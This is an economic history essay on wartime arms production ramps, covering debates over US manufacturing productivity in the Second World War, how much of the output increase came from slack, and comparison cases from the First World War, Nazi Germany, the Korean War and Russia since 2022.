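Field calculates TFP growth by subtracting 0.7 times labor growth and 0.3 times capital growth from output growth. Labor includes changes in weekly hours, and capital includes government-owned plants, which added 50 percent to the private total by 1944. Output is difficult to measure because munitions made up about 40 percent of manufacturing in 1944 and no market set their prices. In a reply to critics, *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, Field (2025) illustrates the problem by comparing two bombers.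 The B-29 cost about three times as much as the older B-24, but it flew farther, carried more bombs and had a pressurized cabin. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth only two, a third of the money spent on B-29s was inflation and productivity was lower than it seemed.

Field uses consumer prices to adjust for inflation because he has no better measure. By a rough calculation, the whole decline in manufacturing productivity since 1941 would disappear if the munitions of 1944 were really worth about 30 percent more than this method implies. They would have to be worth more than twice what it implies for manufacturing to have matched the aircraft plants' gain of 35 percent.

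Field accepts that the yearly wartime figures are uncertain and puts more weight on the change from 1941 to 1948. This avoids most of the problem because the economy was largely civilian in both years. Even by Pearl Harbor, in December 1941, only one in 12 of the aircraft built between 1940 and the end of the war was complete. TFP fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948. That is good evidence that the war left no large, lasting gain in manufacturing productivity, but it doesn't measure how productive factories were in 1944.

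Robert Gordon, whose estimates of the output gap appear above, remains unconvinced by Field. According to Field, Gordon holds that mobilization laid the foundations for the country's rapid postwar growth. Field replies that most of the learning concerned products that the country soon stopped making. In a symposium on Field's work, Peter Meyer pointed out that the new wartime workers had less skill and experience. Field doubts that this mattered much, because skill in making the old products had lost much of its value. At the same symposium, Vincent Geloso presented Canadian data that support Field. American manufacturing productivity also fell in the first years of the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era arms buildups, which is consistent with Field's view.

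Field also criticizes the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production, which seems to show much better results. By 1944 statisticians were estimating more than half of the index by multiplying hours worked by optimistic guesses about rising productivity. The industry figures in the outline of the American ramp come from the same source, so some of them may exaggerate how much output grew.

### One production line and a whole sector

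Ristuccia and Tooze find that output in American metalworking, which includes most aircraft, tank and gun production, rose 3.8-fold between 1929 and 1944, while employment rose 2.3-fold and the number of machine tools rose by only about 40 percent. They attribute just under two-thirds of the growth to total factor productivity, compared with almost half in Germany. Nearly all of the American gain came after 1939, when output per worker was still 7 percent below its 1929 level.

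| | Ilzetzki | Ristuccia and Tooze | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Aircraft production lines | Metalworking | All manufacturing |
| Period | 1942–45 | 1929–44 | 1941–44 |
| Result for TFP | Up about 35% | Just under two-thirds of output growth | Down 3.7% a year |
| Measure of labor | Hours worked | People employed | Hours worked |
| Measure of capital | Floor space in use, adjusted for shifts | Number of machine tools | Value of plant and equipment |

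Ristuccia and Tooze count people and machines, so longer weeks and extra shifts appear as higher productivity. Their figure therefore overstates how much methods improved. It also doesn't show how much some plants depended on new equipment. Between 1940 and 1945, the number of thread grinders in American industry grew almost eightfold and the number of precision boring machines more than sixfold, both faster than output.

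They attribute the contrast with an earlier article, Field (2008), partly to its wider scope and partly to its choice of years, which left out the wartime peak. The second explanation is much weaker now that Field has published figures for 1941 to 1944.

The difference in scope explains more. Hours per aircraft can't be calculated for a production line until it delivers its first aircraft. Ilzetzki also treats each new model as a separate line and compares it only with its own past. If a plant stops making a familiar bomber, spends months retooling and then struggles with a new one, the records show two lines that both improved, but not the loss between them. Field's sector-wide figures include that loss, as well as the new plants that stood idle. Productivity could therefore have risen on almost every line while falling across the sector.

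Manufacturing productivity may have fallen, though by how much is uncertain. Gains like those in the aircraft plants clearly did not spread to the sector as a whole.

### How long a conversion takes to pay for itself

Converting a factory lowers its productivity, in addition to stopping its civilian output during retooling. Suppose a factory with 100,000 hours of labor a month builds ten locomotives, at 10,000 hours each. It spends six months refitting and then builds tanks, each worth as much as a locomotive. The first tank takes 30,000 hours, and each doubling of the total number built cuts the hours per tank by 20 percent.

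The 31st tank takes about 10,000 hours, so the works matches its old productivity after a little over four months of production. It takes much longer to make up for the months of refitting and the slow early tanks. Two years after the conversion began, the works has built about 240 tanks, as many as the locomotives it would have built in that time, and its total stays higher from then on.

If the army changes to a different tank after the first year, the works has built only about 49 tanks instead of 120 locomotives, and much of what it learned is no longer useful. The same calculation applies to a new plant, except that starting it did not require shutting down an efficient civilian line.

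A country at war may accept losing 120 locomotives to gain 49 tanks. But a planner who assumes a converted factory will be as productive as it was in peacetime will greatly overestimate how many tanks it can build in the first year.

The armed forces could shorten the wait by keeping the design unchanged. During the war they bought standard aircraft and made many of the changes in separate modification centers, so the main production lines could keep building the same plane. This approach had a limit, because an outdated fighter was of little use to an air force even if the plant built it efficiently.

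## How much of the American increase came from slack

By one measure, slack accounts for less than a tenth of the growth in American aircraft output between 1939 and 1943. By another, it accounts for between 30 percent and almost half of the growth in all war output. The first measure helps explain how the output of one product could grow so fast, while the second concerns how much civilians had to give up.

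### The growth of aircraft output

The output of an emergency product, M, equals three quantities multiplied together:

M = m × u × Y\*

Here m is the product's share of the country's total output, u is actual output divided by potential output, and Y\* is potential output. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the increase in log M is exactly the sum of the increases in log m, log u and log Y\*. A rise in u is the use of slack, and a rise in Y\* is added potential. A rise in m is loosely diversion, but in a broader sense than the one used so far, because a product's share of output can rise without any fall in civilian production.

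Gordon and Krenn estimate that output rose from 78.1 percent of potential in early 1939 to 101.3 percent at the end of 1941, a 30 percent increase. Aircraft output rose 28.4-fold between 1939 and 1943. Assuming a round 3 percent growth a year, potential output rose 13 percent over those four years. The rest of the growth in aircraft output must have come from aircraft taking a larger share of total output.

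| Term | Multiplied by | Logarithm | Percentage of aircraft growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total output (m) | 19.5 | 2.97 | 88.7 |
| Slack (u) | 1.30 | 0.26 | 7.8 |
| Potential output (Y\*) | 1.13 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| Aircraft output (M) | 28.4 | 3.35 | 100 |

If the gap had never closed but aircraft had still reached the same share of total output, Americans would have made 22 times as many aircraft in 1943 as in 1939, instead of 28 times.

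This result is hard to overturn. If the production index exaggerates the growth in aircraft output twofold, slack still explains just under a tenth of the increase. The country's total output also kept rising after 1941, to well above its estimated potential, and the table doesn't count that rise as slack. But even if all the growth in total output from 1939 to 1943 counted as slack, using the highest of the official estimates, slack would explain only 17 percent of the increase in aircraft output. Manufacturing had more slack than the rest of the economy, and Conversable Economist notes that manufacturing output doubled between 1938 and 1941. A doubling would explain about a fifth of the increase in aircraft output.

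However, the formula would give slack a small role even if idle resources had produced every additional plane. Suppose a country could produce 100 units of goods but produces only 80, one of which is aircraft. It then uses its idle workers and machines to build 20 more units of aircraft, without reducing civilian output. Aircraft output has risen 21-fold and total output by a quarter, so the formula attributes 7 percent of the growth in aircraft output to slack and 93 percent to the rise in aircraft's share of total output. When a product starts from almost nothing, its share has to rise enormously for output to grow this much, wherever the resources come from.

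### The growth of war output in dollars

The alternative is to count dollars. If war output rises by $20 billion and total output rises by $20 billion too, civilian output has not fallen. If total output rises by only $5 billion, civilian output has fallen by $15 billion.

In *National Product, 1939-1943*, Kuznets (1945) divided the country's output into consumer goods, civilian investment and war output. The table gives those figures in 1939 prices, converted with the middle of three price indexes that Kuznets calculated for war goods. War output includes military pay and government-financed arms plants. Privately financed plants count as civilian investment, even if they made arms.

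| $ billion, 1939 prices | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods and services | 64.8 | 68.1 | 72.6 | 69.8 | 70.2 |
| Civilian investment | 13.2 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| War output | 1.0 | 1.9 | 8.2 | 31.8 | 54.9 |
| Total | 79.0 | 86.5 | 100.3 | 109.2 | 127.3 |

Between 1939 and 1943, war output rose by $53.9 billion and total output by $48.3 billion. Growth in total output therefore accounted for 90 percent of the increase in war output, and a $5.6 billion fall in civilian output accounted for the rest. Consumers had slightly more than in 1939, but civilian investment almost stopped. In 1943 the country did not replace all the civilian buildings and machines that wore out.

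Kuznets's figures stop in 1943. For 1944, *Wartime Prosperity?* (Higgs 1992) compares several estimates of national output, including one that excludes all military spending. That estimate is 5 percent higher in 1944 than in 1939, which would mean that the rise in total output was enough to cover the whole increase in war output. But it uses Commerce Department price indexes, which rose less than Kuznets's, so it probably overstates civilian output a little. A safer estimate is that the rise in total output covered at least nine-tenths of the increase in war output by 1944.

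The estimated contribution of slack depends more on the starting year than on the end year. Civilian output rose by $14 billion between 1939 and 1941, then fell by almost $20 billion over the next two years. From 1941 to 1943, higher total output accounted for 58 percent of the increase in war output, and lower civilian output accounted for the other 42 percent. The civilian share for 1941 to 1944, calculated from the estimates in Higgs, is about a quarter.

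Both starting years are reasonable. Someone who was unemployed in 1939 and making refrigerators in 1941 might have been making gun parts in 1943. That person's war work came from slack if the increase is measured from 1939, but from civilian production if it is measured from 1941. Field (2018), in *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output*, notes that less than 5 percent of military spending between 1940 and 1945 had taken place by Pearl Harbor. So nearly all the arms were made after the gap had closed, but many of the people who made them had been idle in 1939.

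### Separating slack from other growth

Not all of the 90 percent came from slack, because total output would have grown somewhat in four years anyway, and by 1943 the economy was producing more than its normal potential.

The output gap averaged roughly 20 percent in 1939, a little less than in the first quarter. Closing it would have added about $20 billion to that year's output. Normal growth of 3 percent a year would have raised potential output by another $12 billion by 1943. In Kuznets's middle case, actual output exceeded that higher potential by $16 billion. The next table shows these amounts as percentages of the increase in war output, for each of the three price indexes.

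| Percentage of the rise in war output, 1939–1943 | Low value of war goods | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the 1939 output gap | 45 | 37 | 31 |
| Normal growth of potential output | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Output above normal potential | 14 | 30 | 40 |
| Lower civilian output | 13 | 10 | 9 |

Slack thus contributed between 31 and 45 percent of the increase. Assuming a different growth rate for potential output would shift some of the increase between the second and third rows but would not change the first.

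Most of the third row probably came from people joining the labor force and from longer hours. The row also includes any output from new war plants beyond what normal investment would have added, and any change in productivity. Counting the whole row as slack would raise slack's contribution to between 59 and 72 percent, a larger effect than that of any other choice in the calculation.

Higgs reports that civilian employment rose from 47.6 percent of the population aged 14 and over in 1940 to 57.9 percent in 1944, despite the draft. Over the same years, the average week in manufacturing lengthened from 38.1 to 45.2 hours. Field gives 40.2 hours for 1948, when the economy was again close to full employment. By that standard, about two of the seven added hours were a return to a normal week and the other five were extra effort. Most of the newcomers were a labor reserve, for the reasons given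 earlier. The low end of the range, which excludes both the newcomers and the longer hours, is therefore closer to slack as defined here, although it misses some people who had given up looking for work.

Counting workers instead of dollars gives a similar answer. In Higgs's figures, soldiers, civilian employees of the armed forces and workers in defense industries grew from 1.8 percent of the labor force in fiscal year 1940 to 40.3 percent in 1944. The labor force also grew by about 10 million, so defense employment rose by roughly 25 million people. On net, about 8 million of them came from unemployment or relief jobs, 7 million from civilian jobs and the rest from the growth of the labor force.

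By this count, slack supplied 31 percent of the people, or a little under a fifth if we treat relief workers as already employed. The count treats a soldier and a machinist as equal and ignores changes in hours, but it has the great advantage of needing no wartime prices.

### What was a bomber worth?

Economists need prices to combine bombers and shoes into one measure of output, but no market set the prices of munitions, and many of the weapons of 1943 had no 1939 price because they did not yet exist.

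Kuznets tried to value war goods at what they would have cost in 1939 if experienced peacetime industries had made them. To do this, he had to guess how efficiently the war industries used their workers, machines and materials. He set the 1939 efficiency of five comparable industries, including metalworking, chemicals and construction, at 100. He then worked out three cases, assuming that arms production and war construction had reached 80, 105 or 130 by the first half of 1943. In these cases, the $81.3 billion of war output in 1943 was worth $44.7 billion, $54.9 billion and $64.5 billion respectively in 1939 prices.

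These cases were only illustrations, but Kuznets preferred the lowest because of scattered evidence that labor and materials were wasted. In that case, slack's contribution is 45 percent, the top of the range, because the idle resources of 1939 could have supplied more of the arms if the arms were worth less.

Gordon and Krenn repeat an old saying among economists that the Second World War looks larger in official statistics each time statisticians move the base year later. Prices of government purchases have risen faster than other prices since the 1930s, so valuing wartime output at later prices gives those purchases more weight. In 1941, government spending was 21 percent of national output at 1937 prices and 30 percent at 2005 prices.

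This helps explain why Higgs found such different estimates of how much output grew between 1939 and 1944. An official estimate from 1975 gives 73 percent and one from 1990 gives 93 percent. A revised estimate by Kuznets, which lowers the value of some overpriced arms and leaves out soldiers' pay and upkeep, gives 36 percent.

Higgs goes further and argues that no meaningful total exists, because when the government decides what factories make and suppresses market prices, nothing shows what the goods are worth. The official figures for 1946 support this objection. They show output falling 20.6 percent, the largest fall in American history according to the Independent Institute, in a year when consumers could buy cars again and few people were unemployed.

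This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for total output, but it has less effect on the estimate that the rise in total output equaled about 90 percent of the rise in war output. Changing the value assigned to war goods changes war output and total output by the same number of dollars, so the share ranges only from 87 to 91 percent across Kuznets's three cases.

Errors in civilian prices matter more. Price controls kept official prices down while quality fell and black markets grew, and Kuznets allowed for only part of this. Higgs prefers a price index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, which rises 40 percent between 1939 and 1943, compared with 34 percent for Kuznets's index of consumer prices. Applying it to Kuznets's spending figures raises the civilian contribution since 1939 from 10 to 16 percent.

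Using the same index, Higgs finds that consumption per person fell 6 percent between 1941 and 1943. Gordon and Krenn, who use official prices, find that Americans bought more services and nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, in every quarter from 1942 to 1945 than in the last quarter of 1941.

Part of the disagreement is about how to count soldiers. Higgs divides consumption by a population that includes them, but their food and clothing count as military spending. Kuznets estimated that including soldiers' basic needs would have added $2 billion to $3 billion to consumption in 1942. Higgs accepts that civilians did better than the per-person average suggests, because the civilian population fell by almost five million. But none of the figures account for crowded housing, time spent in lines or a rise of more than 30 percent in the rate of disabling injuries in factories.

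### The same program from full employment

If the United States had been at full employment in 1939, with the same people and factories, total output that year would have been about $99 billion instead of $79 billion, and almost all of the difference would have gone to civilians. Producing the same $54.9 billion of war goods in 1943 would then have meant taking much more away from them.

How much more depends on whether it could still have drawn on newcomers and overtime. The table uses Kuznets's middle case and shows both possibilities.

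| $ billion, 1939 prices | Actual | Full employment, with extra labor | Full employment, without extra labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian output, 1939 | 78.0 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Total output, 1943 | 127.3 | 127.3 | 111.2 |
| War output, 1943 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 54.9 |
| Civilian output, 1943 | 72.4 | 72.4 | 56.2 |
| Fall in civilian output | 7% | 26% | 42% |

With the extra labor, civilian output would have had to fall by about a quarter, not much more than the 21 percent it actually fell between 1941 and 1943. Americans would have had the same goods in 1943 as they did, but would have started from a higher standard of living. Most of the fall could again have come from investment. If investment had started at the same share of civilian output as in 1941 and fallen to its actual 1943 level, consumption would have had to fall by 9 percent.

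Without the extra labor, consumption would have had to fall by 30 percent. Total civilian output would have fallen by 32 to 52 percent, depending on the value of the war goods, and by 42 percent in the middle case.

The government could instead have protected civilian output and accepted fewer arms. It could then have produced about $30 billion of war goods in 1943 with the extra labor, just over half of the actual amount, or $13 billion without that labor.

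A country that started at full employment would probably have fallen between the two cases. It would still have had a labor reserve, but its workers would already have been working normal hours. The First World War suggests that output would have been hard to raise. Kuznets (1945) estimates in *National Product in World Wars I and II* that real output grew by less than 1 percent between 1916 and 1918, compared with 27 percent between 1941 and 1943. He thought unused resources were probably the main reason for the faster growth in the second war. Factory employees had worked 51 hours a week in 1914 but only 38 in 1939, so there was much more room to lengthen the week in the second war. The comparison is rough, because the data for the first war are poor and the United States was in it for only 19 months.

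These calculations also assume that factories could have switched to arms as easily from full employment as from a slump. They probably could not, because firms with full order books have little idle floor space and, like the carmakers, good reason to resist conversion. A fully employed country might therefore have taken longer to reach the same output, even if its civilians had accepted the sacrifice.

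### Was new capacity the main source?

Reed and colleagues wrote in 1984 that the United States doubled the size of its economy during the war, "primarily by building new productive capabilities." The evidence supports this claim well for particular war products but not for the whole economy.

The claim that output doubled is an exaggeration. The official estimate available at the time showed growth of 73 percent between 1939 and 1944, and Kuznets's middle case gives 61 percent for 1939 to 1943. Closing the output gap accounts for about 41 percent of the growth in Kuznets's middle case. New capacity could account for at most the remaining 59 percent, and only if newcomers to the workforce and longer hours had added nothing.

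A standard calculation of capital's contribution gives a much smaller figure. Government-owned plants added 50 percent to manufacturers' private capital. With Field's weight of 0.3 for capital, that addition would raise manufacturing output by 13 percent if labor and productivity stayed the same. Because the calculation treats all machines as interchangeable, it understates what new plants contributed to the output of products that converted factories could not make, such as aluminum.

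Reed and colleagues draw their evidence largely from work of that kind: synthetic rubber, the final assembly of aircraft, and magnesium, whose output rose to 50 times its earlier rate. The word "primarily" is fair for these products because the country had little idle capacity to restart.

For war output as a whole, no calculation can separate the contribution of new plants from that of the people who worked in them. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* reports that by 1944 more than half of the workers in manufacturing, mining and construction were on military contracts. If a shell-loading plant was staffed by people who had been unemployed in 1939, its output counts as new capacity when classified by building, but largely as slack when classified by what civilians lost. The shells could not have been made without the plant, and the plant would have had to take workers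 from other jobs if it had not hired the unemployed.

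## Ramps that began near full employment

A fully employed America in 1939 is hypothetical, but several countries have begun ramps when few people were out of work. The United States did so when it entered the First World War in April 1917 and, less clearly, when the Korean War began in June 1950. Nazi Germany kept raising arms output after it ran out of unemployed workers in the late 1930s, and Russia has raised its output under similar conditions since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. All of these economies had some slack, but each government had to find most of its workers and machines elsewhere.

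### The United States in the First World War

The United States was in recession when war broke out in Europe in 1914, with 7.9 percent of its labor force unemployed. European orders for food and munitions then started a long boom. By 1916 unemployment had fallen to 5.1 percent, according to *Until It's Over, Over There* (Rockoff 2004). Private employers outside farming added 2.5 million workers between 1914 and 1916, but only 0.8 million in the next two years. Steel and industrial output had nearly reached their wartime maximum when the country declared war, because manufacturers had already brought older equipment back into use.

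The number of people at work or in uniform still rose by 3.9 million between 1916 and 1918, while the number of unemployed fell by 1.5 million, to 1.4 percent of the labor force. The unemployed could therefore account for about 39 percent of the increase, close to their 43 percent share of the increase between 1940 and 1944. The big difference was that the pool was smaller in the First World War. The 1.5 million equaled about 4 percent of those at work in 1916, whereas the 7.5 million who left unemployment or relief in the Second World War equaled about 14 percent of the 1940 labor force.

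Total output grew much less than in the Second World War. It rose by 7.7 percent from 1916 to 1918 in the series Rockoff uses, but by less than 1 percent in Kuznets's estimate. Average hours outside farming fell by 2.4 percent because unions, with some government support, were pushing for the eight-hour day. The war took about 23 percent of output in 1918. Even with the 7.7 percent rise, what remained for all other purposes was 17 percent below the country's total output in 1916, when its own armed forces took very little.

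A country that enters a war with a small army needs far more production at first than later. *The War with Germany*, an official statistical summary, illustrates this with the Army's three-inch field gun. The Army had 544 in April 1917, and the 42 divisions it planned needed about 3,200, including reserves and guns in transit. Equipping those divisions within a reasonable time would take 300 or 400 new guns a month, but keeping them supplied afterward would take only about 100, so most of the capacity would then be idle.

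In June 1917 the Army decided to keep its own guns for training and to buy artillery for its first divisions from France and Britain, which received steel, copper and other raw materials in return. American factories would equip the later divisions. According to an account of the munitions program reprinted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (1919), the Army gave up a small early output of guns to build larger plants. Rockoff, by contrast, writes that the country's general policy was to put its resources into current production, since new plants might finish too late, and that it built the factories first only in the Second World War. That may be true of steel, but it doesn't fit artillery or ships.

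The table shows how late the weapons came. Its last column divides total output by output in the best month, usually October 1918. A low number means factories had barely reached full speed when Germany signed the armistice on November 11. The totals include some items that factories finished after the armistice.

| Product | Total made | Best month | Total as months of best output |
|---|---|---|---|
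| Rifles | 3,550,000 | 271,000 | 13.1 |
| Artillery pieces | 3,077 | 410 | 7.5 |
| Artillery shells | 20,326,000 | 3,072,000 | 6.6 |
| Machine guns | 226,557 | 35,000 | 6.5 |
| Liberty aircraft engines | 13,574 | 3,850 | 3.5 |
| DH-4 bombers | 3,227 | 1,100 | 2.9 |

Rifles came first because the factories already existed. Several had been making Enfield rifles for Britain and switched to a version that fired American cartridges. Car companies, including Packard and Ford, built the Liberty engine, and by October 1918 they were making it at a rate of 46,000 a year. This conversion was fast, but airframe production lagged. Rockoff notes that it was hard to find an airplane to put the engine in, and that fewer than a quarter of the planes American pilots flew at the front were American-made.

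In artillery production, one missing part could hold up all the others. According to *The War with Germany*, planners did not learn to balance the output of different components until about the end of the war. After the armistice, factories completed hundreds of guns by making a single missing component. Nearly all the shells that American troops fired at the front were French, although American factories had made millions by the end of the war.

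Vawter (1983), in *Industrial Mobilization: The Relevant History*, blames a complete lack of prewar plans. The government ordered 50,000 guns, of which 143 reached American forces in time for use, and 23,405 tanks, none of which did. Rockoff puts more weight on the shortness of the war, because output of many weapons was rising steeply when it ended. A comparison with Britain supports Rockoff. In its first 20 months at war, the United States made fewer light guns than Britain had in its first 20, but more heavy guns and shells. However, the Americans had the advantage of factories already working on Allied orders.

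American factories also made more than American troops used in battle. General Pershing held back the new Browning machine guns until September 1918, partly because he feared that Germany would capture one and copy it. American plants made as much smokeless powder as Britain and France combined, and the Allies used much of it.

### New shipyards in 1917 and 1918

Shipbuilding depended most on new plants. In April 1917 the country had 61 yards for larger ships, only 37 of which could build in steel. Mattox's *Building the Emergency Fleet* (1920) counts 216 yards at work for the government's Emergency Fleet Corporation just before the armistice, 111 of them new. Mattox had run the corporation's publications section and wrote partly to celebrate it. The later count also includes yards that made tugs and barges, so comparing the two counts exaggerates the growth. Building berths are a better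 measure. Of the yards' 970 berths, 558 (58 percent) had been added since the war began.

Existing yards delivered the first ships. In August 1917 the government took over steel ships already under construction, and its monthly spending on them peaked in January 1918. Monthly spending on the steel ships it ordered itself peaked in December 1918, a month after the armistice. The largest new yard, Hog Island near Philadelphia, had 50 berths. It launched its first ship in August 1918 and delivered it that December.

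The government turned to other materials because steel shipyards were in short supply. It contracted for more than 1,000 wooden ships and barges, of which builders completed 589, according to the Naval Marine Archive's *Wooden Ships and Barges*. Some yards that opened for the emergency never finished a ship. Officials also experimented with concrete. A private company in San Francisco launched a 5,000-ton concrete steamer in March 1918, and it came through severe gales with only slight cracks. But Mattox explains that by then the country could build hulls faster than it could make their engines and boilers, so cheaper hulls no longer increased the number of finished ships.

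Shipbuilders also lacked qualified workers, which the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Ship Construction* lists among their main obstacles, along with bad weather, poor transport and quarrels between officials. The new yards drew so many people that rents rose nearby, and the government had to pay for housing.

The general price level rose by 41 percent between 1916 and 1918, and the government covered about a fifth of the war's cost by creating money. In January 1918 extreme cold and a flood of freight bound for a few eastern ports jammed the railroads. Coal deliveries almost stopped, factories closed for lack of fuel, and steel output fell sharply. An early priority scheme had made the jam worse because railroads favored any car labeled as carrying war goods, and these cars filled the tracks near the ports with nobody to unload them. Once the jam cleared, industrial production returned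 to its earlier level but did not rise much above it.

### Germany's "armament miracle"

Registered unemployment in Germany fell from about 1.6 million in 1936 to about 0.4 million in 1938. Yet the official index of German arms production more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Many historians have credited the increase to Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942. In the usual account, Speer cut the number of weapon types, made firms share their methods and moved them to fixed-price contracts. The old contracts paid a firm its costs plus a percentage, so higher costs meant higher profits, whereas fixed prices let it keep some of what it saved.

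*Demystifying the German "armament miracle" during World War II* (Budraß, Scherner and Streb, 2005) tested this account against the annual audits of seven aircraft manufacturers. These firms made up about half of the industry, and aircraft made up about 40 percent of German arms output. Six of the seven worked on the Ju 88, a twin-engine bomber the government had chosen in 1938 for long production runs.

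The index exaggerates the increase. Speer's statisticians measured growth from the first two months of 1942, when output was unusually low. They included weapons made in occupied countries, such as Poland, where arms production for Germany nearly quadrupled in a little over two years. They also counted repaired aircraft. Historians who divided this output by the number of arms workers inside Germany, which rose by only 30 percent, therefore found an improbably large gain in productivity.

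In the aircraft firms, productivity grew fastest before Speer became armaments minister in 1942. Value added (a firm's output minus the materials and parts it bought) per production worker grew by 17.3 percent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 percent in 1940, 6.0 percent in 1941, 3.5 percent in 1942 and 3.7 percent in 1943. The government had introduced fixed prices for aircraft in 1937, five years before it applied them generally.

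Three of the firms averaged 100,000 working hours per Ju 88 in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. By 1943 Junkers, the largest firm, needed only about 7,000. This decline resembles the learning curve described above, though individual workers probably weren't the ones who learned, since Junkers lost between a fifth and a third of its employees every year. Budraß and colleagues conclude that managers did most of the learning, by introducing assembly lines and interchangeable parts. At Siebel, a smaller firm, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one bomber fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943.

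Their revised article, *Fixed-price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2009), names outsourcing as the other main source of productivity growth. This weakens the evidence from hours per aircraft. If a firm starts buying a wing it used to make, its own hours fall even if the wing takes just as much work. Value added per worker is a better measure because it leaves out purchased parts, and it rose much less.

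The other source of growth was expansion. Before 1941 the seven firms' plant and equipment grew by an average of 18.3 percent a year and their production workforce by 24.5 percent. Aircraft makers had entered the war with more machines than they could staff and rarely had enough workers for a second or third shift, so at first they lengthened the working week. At Junkers the week rose from 53 hours in 1938–39 to 58 in 1940–41. After 1941, when productivity was growing slowly, most of the increase in output came from more workers, more equipment and fuller use of both.

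Many of those workers were forced laborers. The army had drafted 5.6 million Germans by 1940 and 12.4 million by 1944. German women did not fill the gap. At one plant run by the manufacturer Arado, 74 percent of female production workers quit in 1940. The regime instead brought in foreign civilians, many of whom it had deported from their homes, as well as prisoners of war and concentration camp prisoners. By the summer of 1944, more than 7 million foreigners were working in Germany, about a quarter of the workforce.

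At Junkers, foreign civilians made up more than a third of all employees in September 1943. In 1942, Heinkel took prisoners from the nearby concentration camp so that its Oranienburg plant could run more than one shift. Prisoners made up 11 percent of the plant's production workers in September 1942 and 53 percent by March 1944. The camps worked many such prisoners to death. Forced labor also lowered the firms' costs. Junkers cut its labor cost per Ju 88 by 60 percent in two years, partly because it paid forced workers less than Germans.

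Early investment and learning explain much of Germany's production growth, as Budraß and colleagues argue, but Germany got around its labor shortage by enslaving people from other countries. The German case therefore does not show that good management can replace missing workers. It is unclear whether learning mattered as much for tanks or ammunition, because the audits cover only aircraft.

The audits also confirm that changing products could seriously disrupt production. Heinkel's Oranienburg plant switched from complete bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, to a new heavy bomber in 1942 and to fighters in 1944. It was the only one of the seven firms whose productivity kept falling, though the sudden arrival of untrained prisoners also contributed to the decline. Henschel had nearly finished converting to a heavy fighter in 1943 when the government withdrew the order, and it had to set up its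 Ju 88 line again.

### The Korean War

American unemployment was about 5.4 percent in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South, and falling as the country recovered from a recession. It averaged 3.3 percent in 1951 and 2.9 percent in 1953. Manufacturers were using about 83 percent of their capacity in 1950, but steel mills were using about 97 percent. The economy had some room to grow, but little of it was in the basic industries that arms programs need.

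The government was preparing for a much larger war than the one in Korea. Vawter explains that officials feared a Soviet atomic attack by 1954 and made that year their deadline for being ready. Being ready meant having soldiers, weapons, stockpiles of raw materials, and spare factories that could start production at short notice. Officials wanted the economy to grow enough to supply civilians at the same time. Converting existing factories would have worked against this, so the government encouraged firms to build new ones.

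The federal government's main tool was the five-year tax write-off introduced in 1940. The government approved $23.1 billion of private investment for the write-off, although firms could usually deduct only part of the cost that quickly. It had spent about $18 billion on industrial plant during all of the Second World War, when prices were roughly a third lower. Steelmakers raised their capacity from about 100 million tons a year at the start of 1950 to 124 million at the start of 1954. Firms would have built some of the new plants anyway, because demand for steel and other goods was strong.

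Military spending rose from about 5 percent of national output to about 14 percent in three years, while total output rose by about 18 percent. By a rough calculation, the military took two-thirds of the added output, and civilian output still grew by about 7 percent. A country near full employment can thus expand its military production without reducing civilian output, if the program is small enough and the economy keeps growing. The same growth would have covered only a small part of the increase in U.S. military production after 1941.

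Prices rose first, as consumers and firms that remembered the shortages of World War II rushed to buy. Consumer prices were 7.9 percent higher in 1951 than in 1950. The government froze prices and wages in January 1951. With machine tools still scarce, the Truman administration postponed some of its production targets in early 1952.

### Russia since 2022

Russia's official unemployment rate was just over 4 percent when it invaded Ukraine and a little over 2 percent in 2025. This drop understates how scarce workers became, because the army recruited hundreds of thousands of people and hundreds of thousands more left the country. There was some slack early on, however, because Russian car production fell by about two-thirds in 2022 after foreign carmakers pulled out and sanctions cut off parts.

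Russian arms factories raised wages to attract workers and ran extra shifts, with many operating around the clock. President Vladimir Putin said in early 2024 that the industry had created 520,000 jobs in a year and a half. Companies also reopened Soviet-era workshops and took old vehicles out of storage. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, estimated that year that Russia was delivering about 1,500 tanks a year, but about 80 percent of its armored vehicles were refurbished.

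A stored tank is closer to a half-finished product than to an idle worker or machine, because Soviet factories put in most of the labor and steel decades ago. Refurbishing it is much quicker than building a new one, but a country can do this only until the usable hulls run out. Counting refurbished tanks as new production makes a ramp look larger than it is, just as counting repaired aircraft inflated Speer's index.

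Russia's total output fell slightly in 2022, grew by more than 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024, and then by only about 1 percent in 2025. Military spending rose from less than 4 percent of output before the invasion of Ukraine to about 7 percent in 2024. Consumer prices rose by 9.5 percent in 2024, and the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21 percent that October to slow inflation. By the end of 2025, inflation was below 6 percent. Many households did well for a time because employers were competing for scarce workers and wages rose faster than prices.

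The slowdown is consistent with running out of workers, but high interest rates and weaker oil revenue would also have slowed the economy. The figures also come from a government at war that has stopped publishing much of its industrial data.

Besides a shortage of workers, a lack of orders can hold back a ramp, as it recently did in Germany. Germany had a larger industrial economy than Russia and similarly low unemployment, but its government ordered far fewer weapons, and its military capacity grew only marginally after the 2022 invasion. Bruegel's *Fit for war in decades* (2024) calculates that at the rate Germany was then buying weapons, it would need about 40 years to get back to its 2004 number of tanks and 100 years for howitzers.

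### Why the cases don't isolate the effect of slack

The table compares the four ramps. Some of its figures are rough, especially the German and Russian ones.

| | United States, 1917–18 | Germany, 1938–44 | United States, 1950–53 | Russia, 2022–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment near the start | 5.1% (1916) | Very low | 5.4% | Just over 4% |
| Use of capacity near the start | Steel output at its wartime maximum | Spare machines in aircraft plants | 83% in manufacturing, 97% in steel | About 80% |
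| Growth in total output | 1–8% in two years | About a quarter in six years | 18% in three years | About 7% in three years, then slower |
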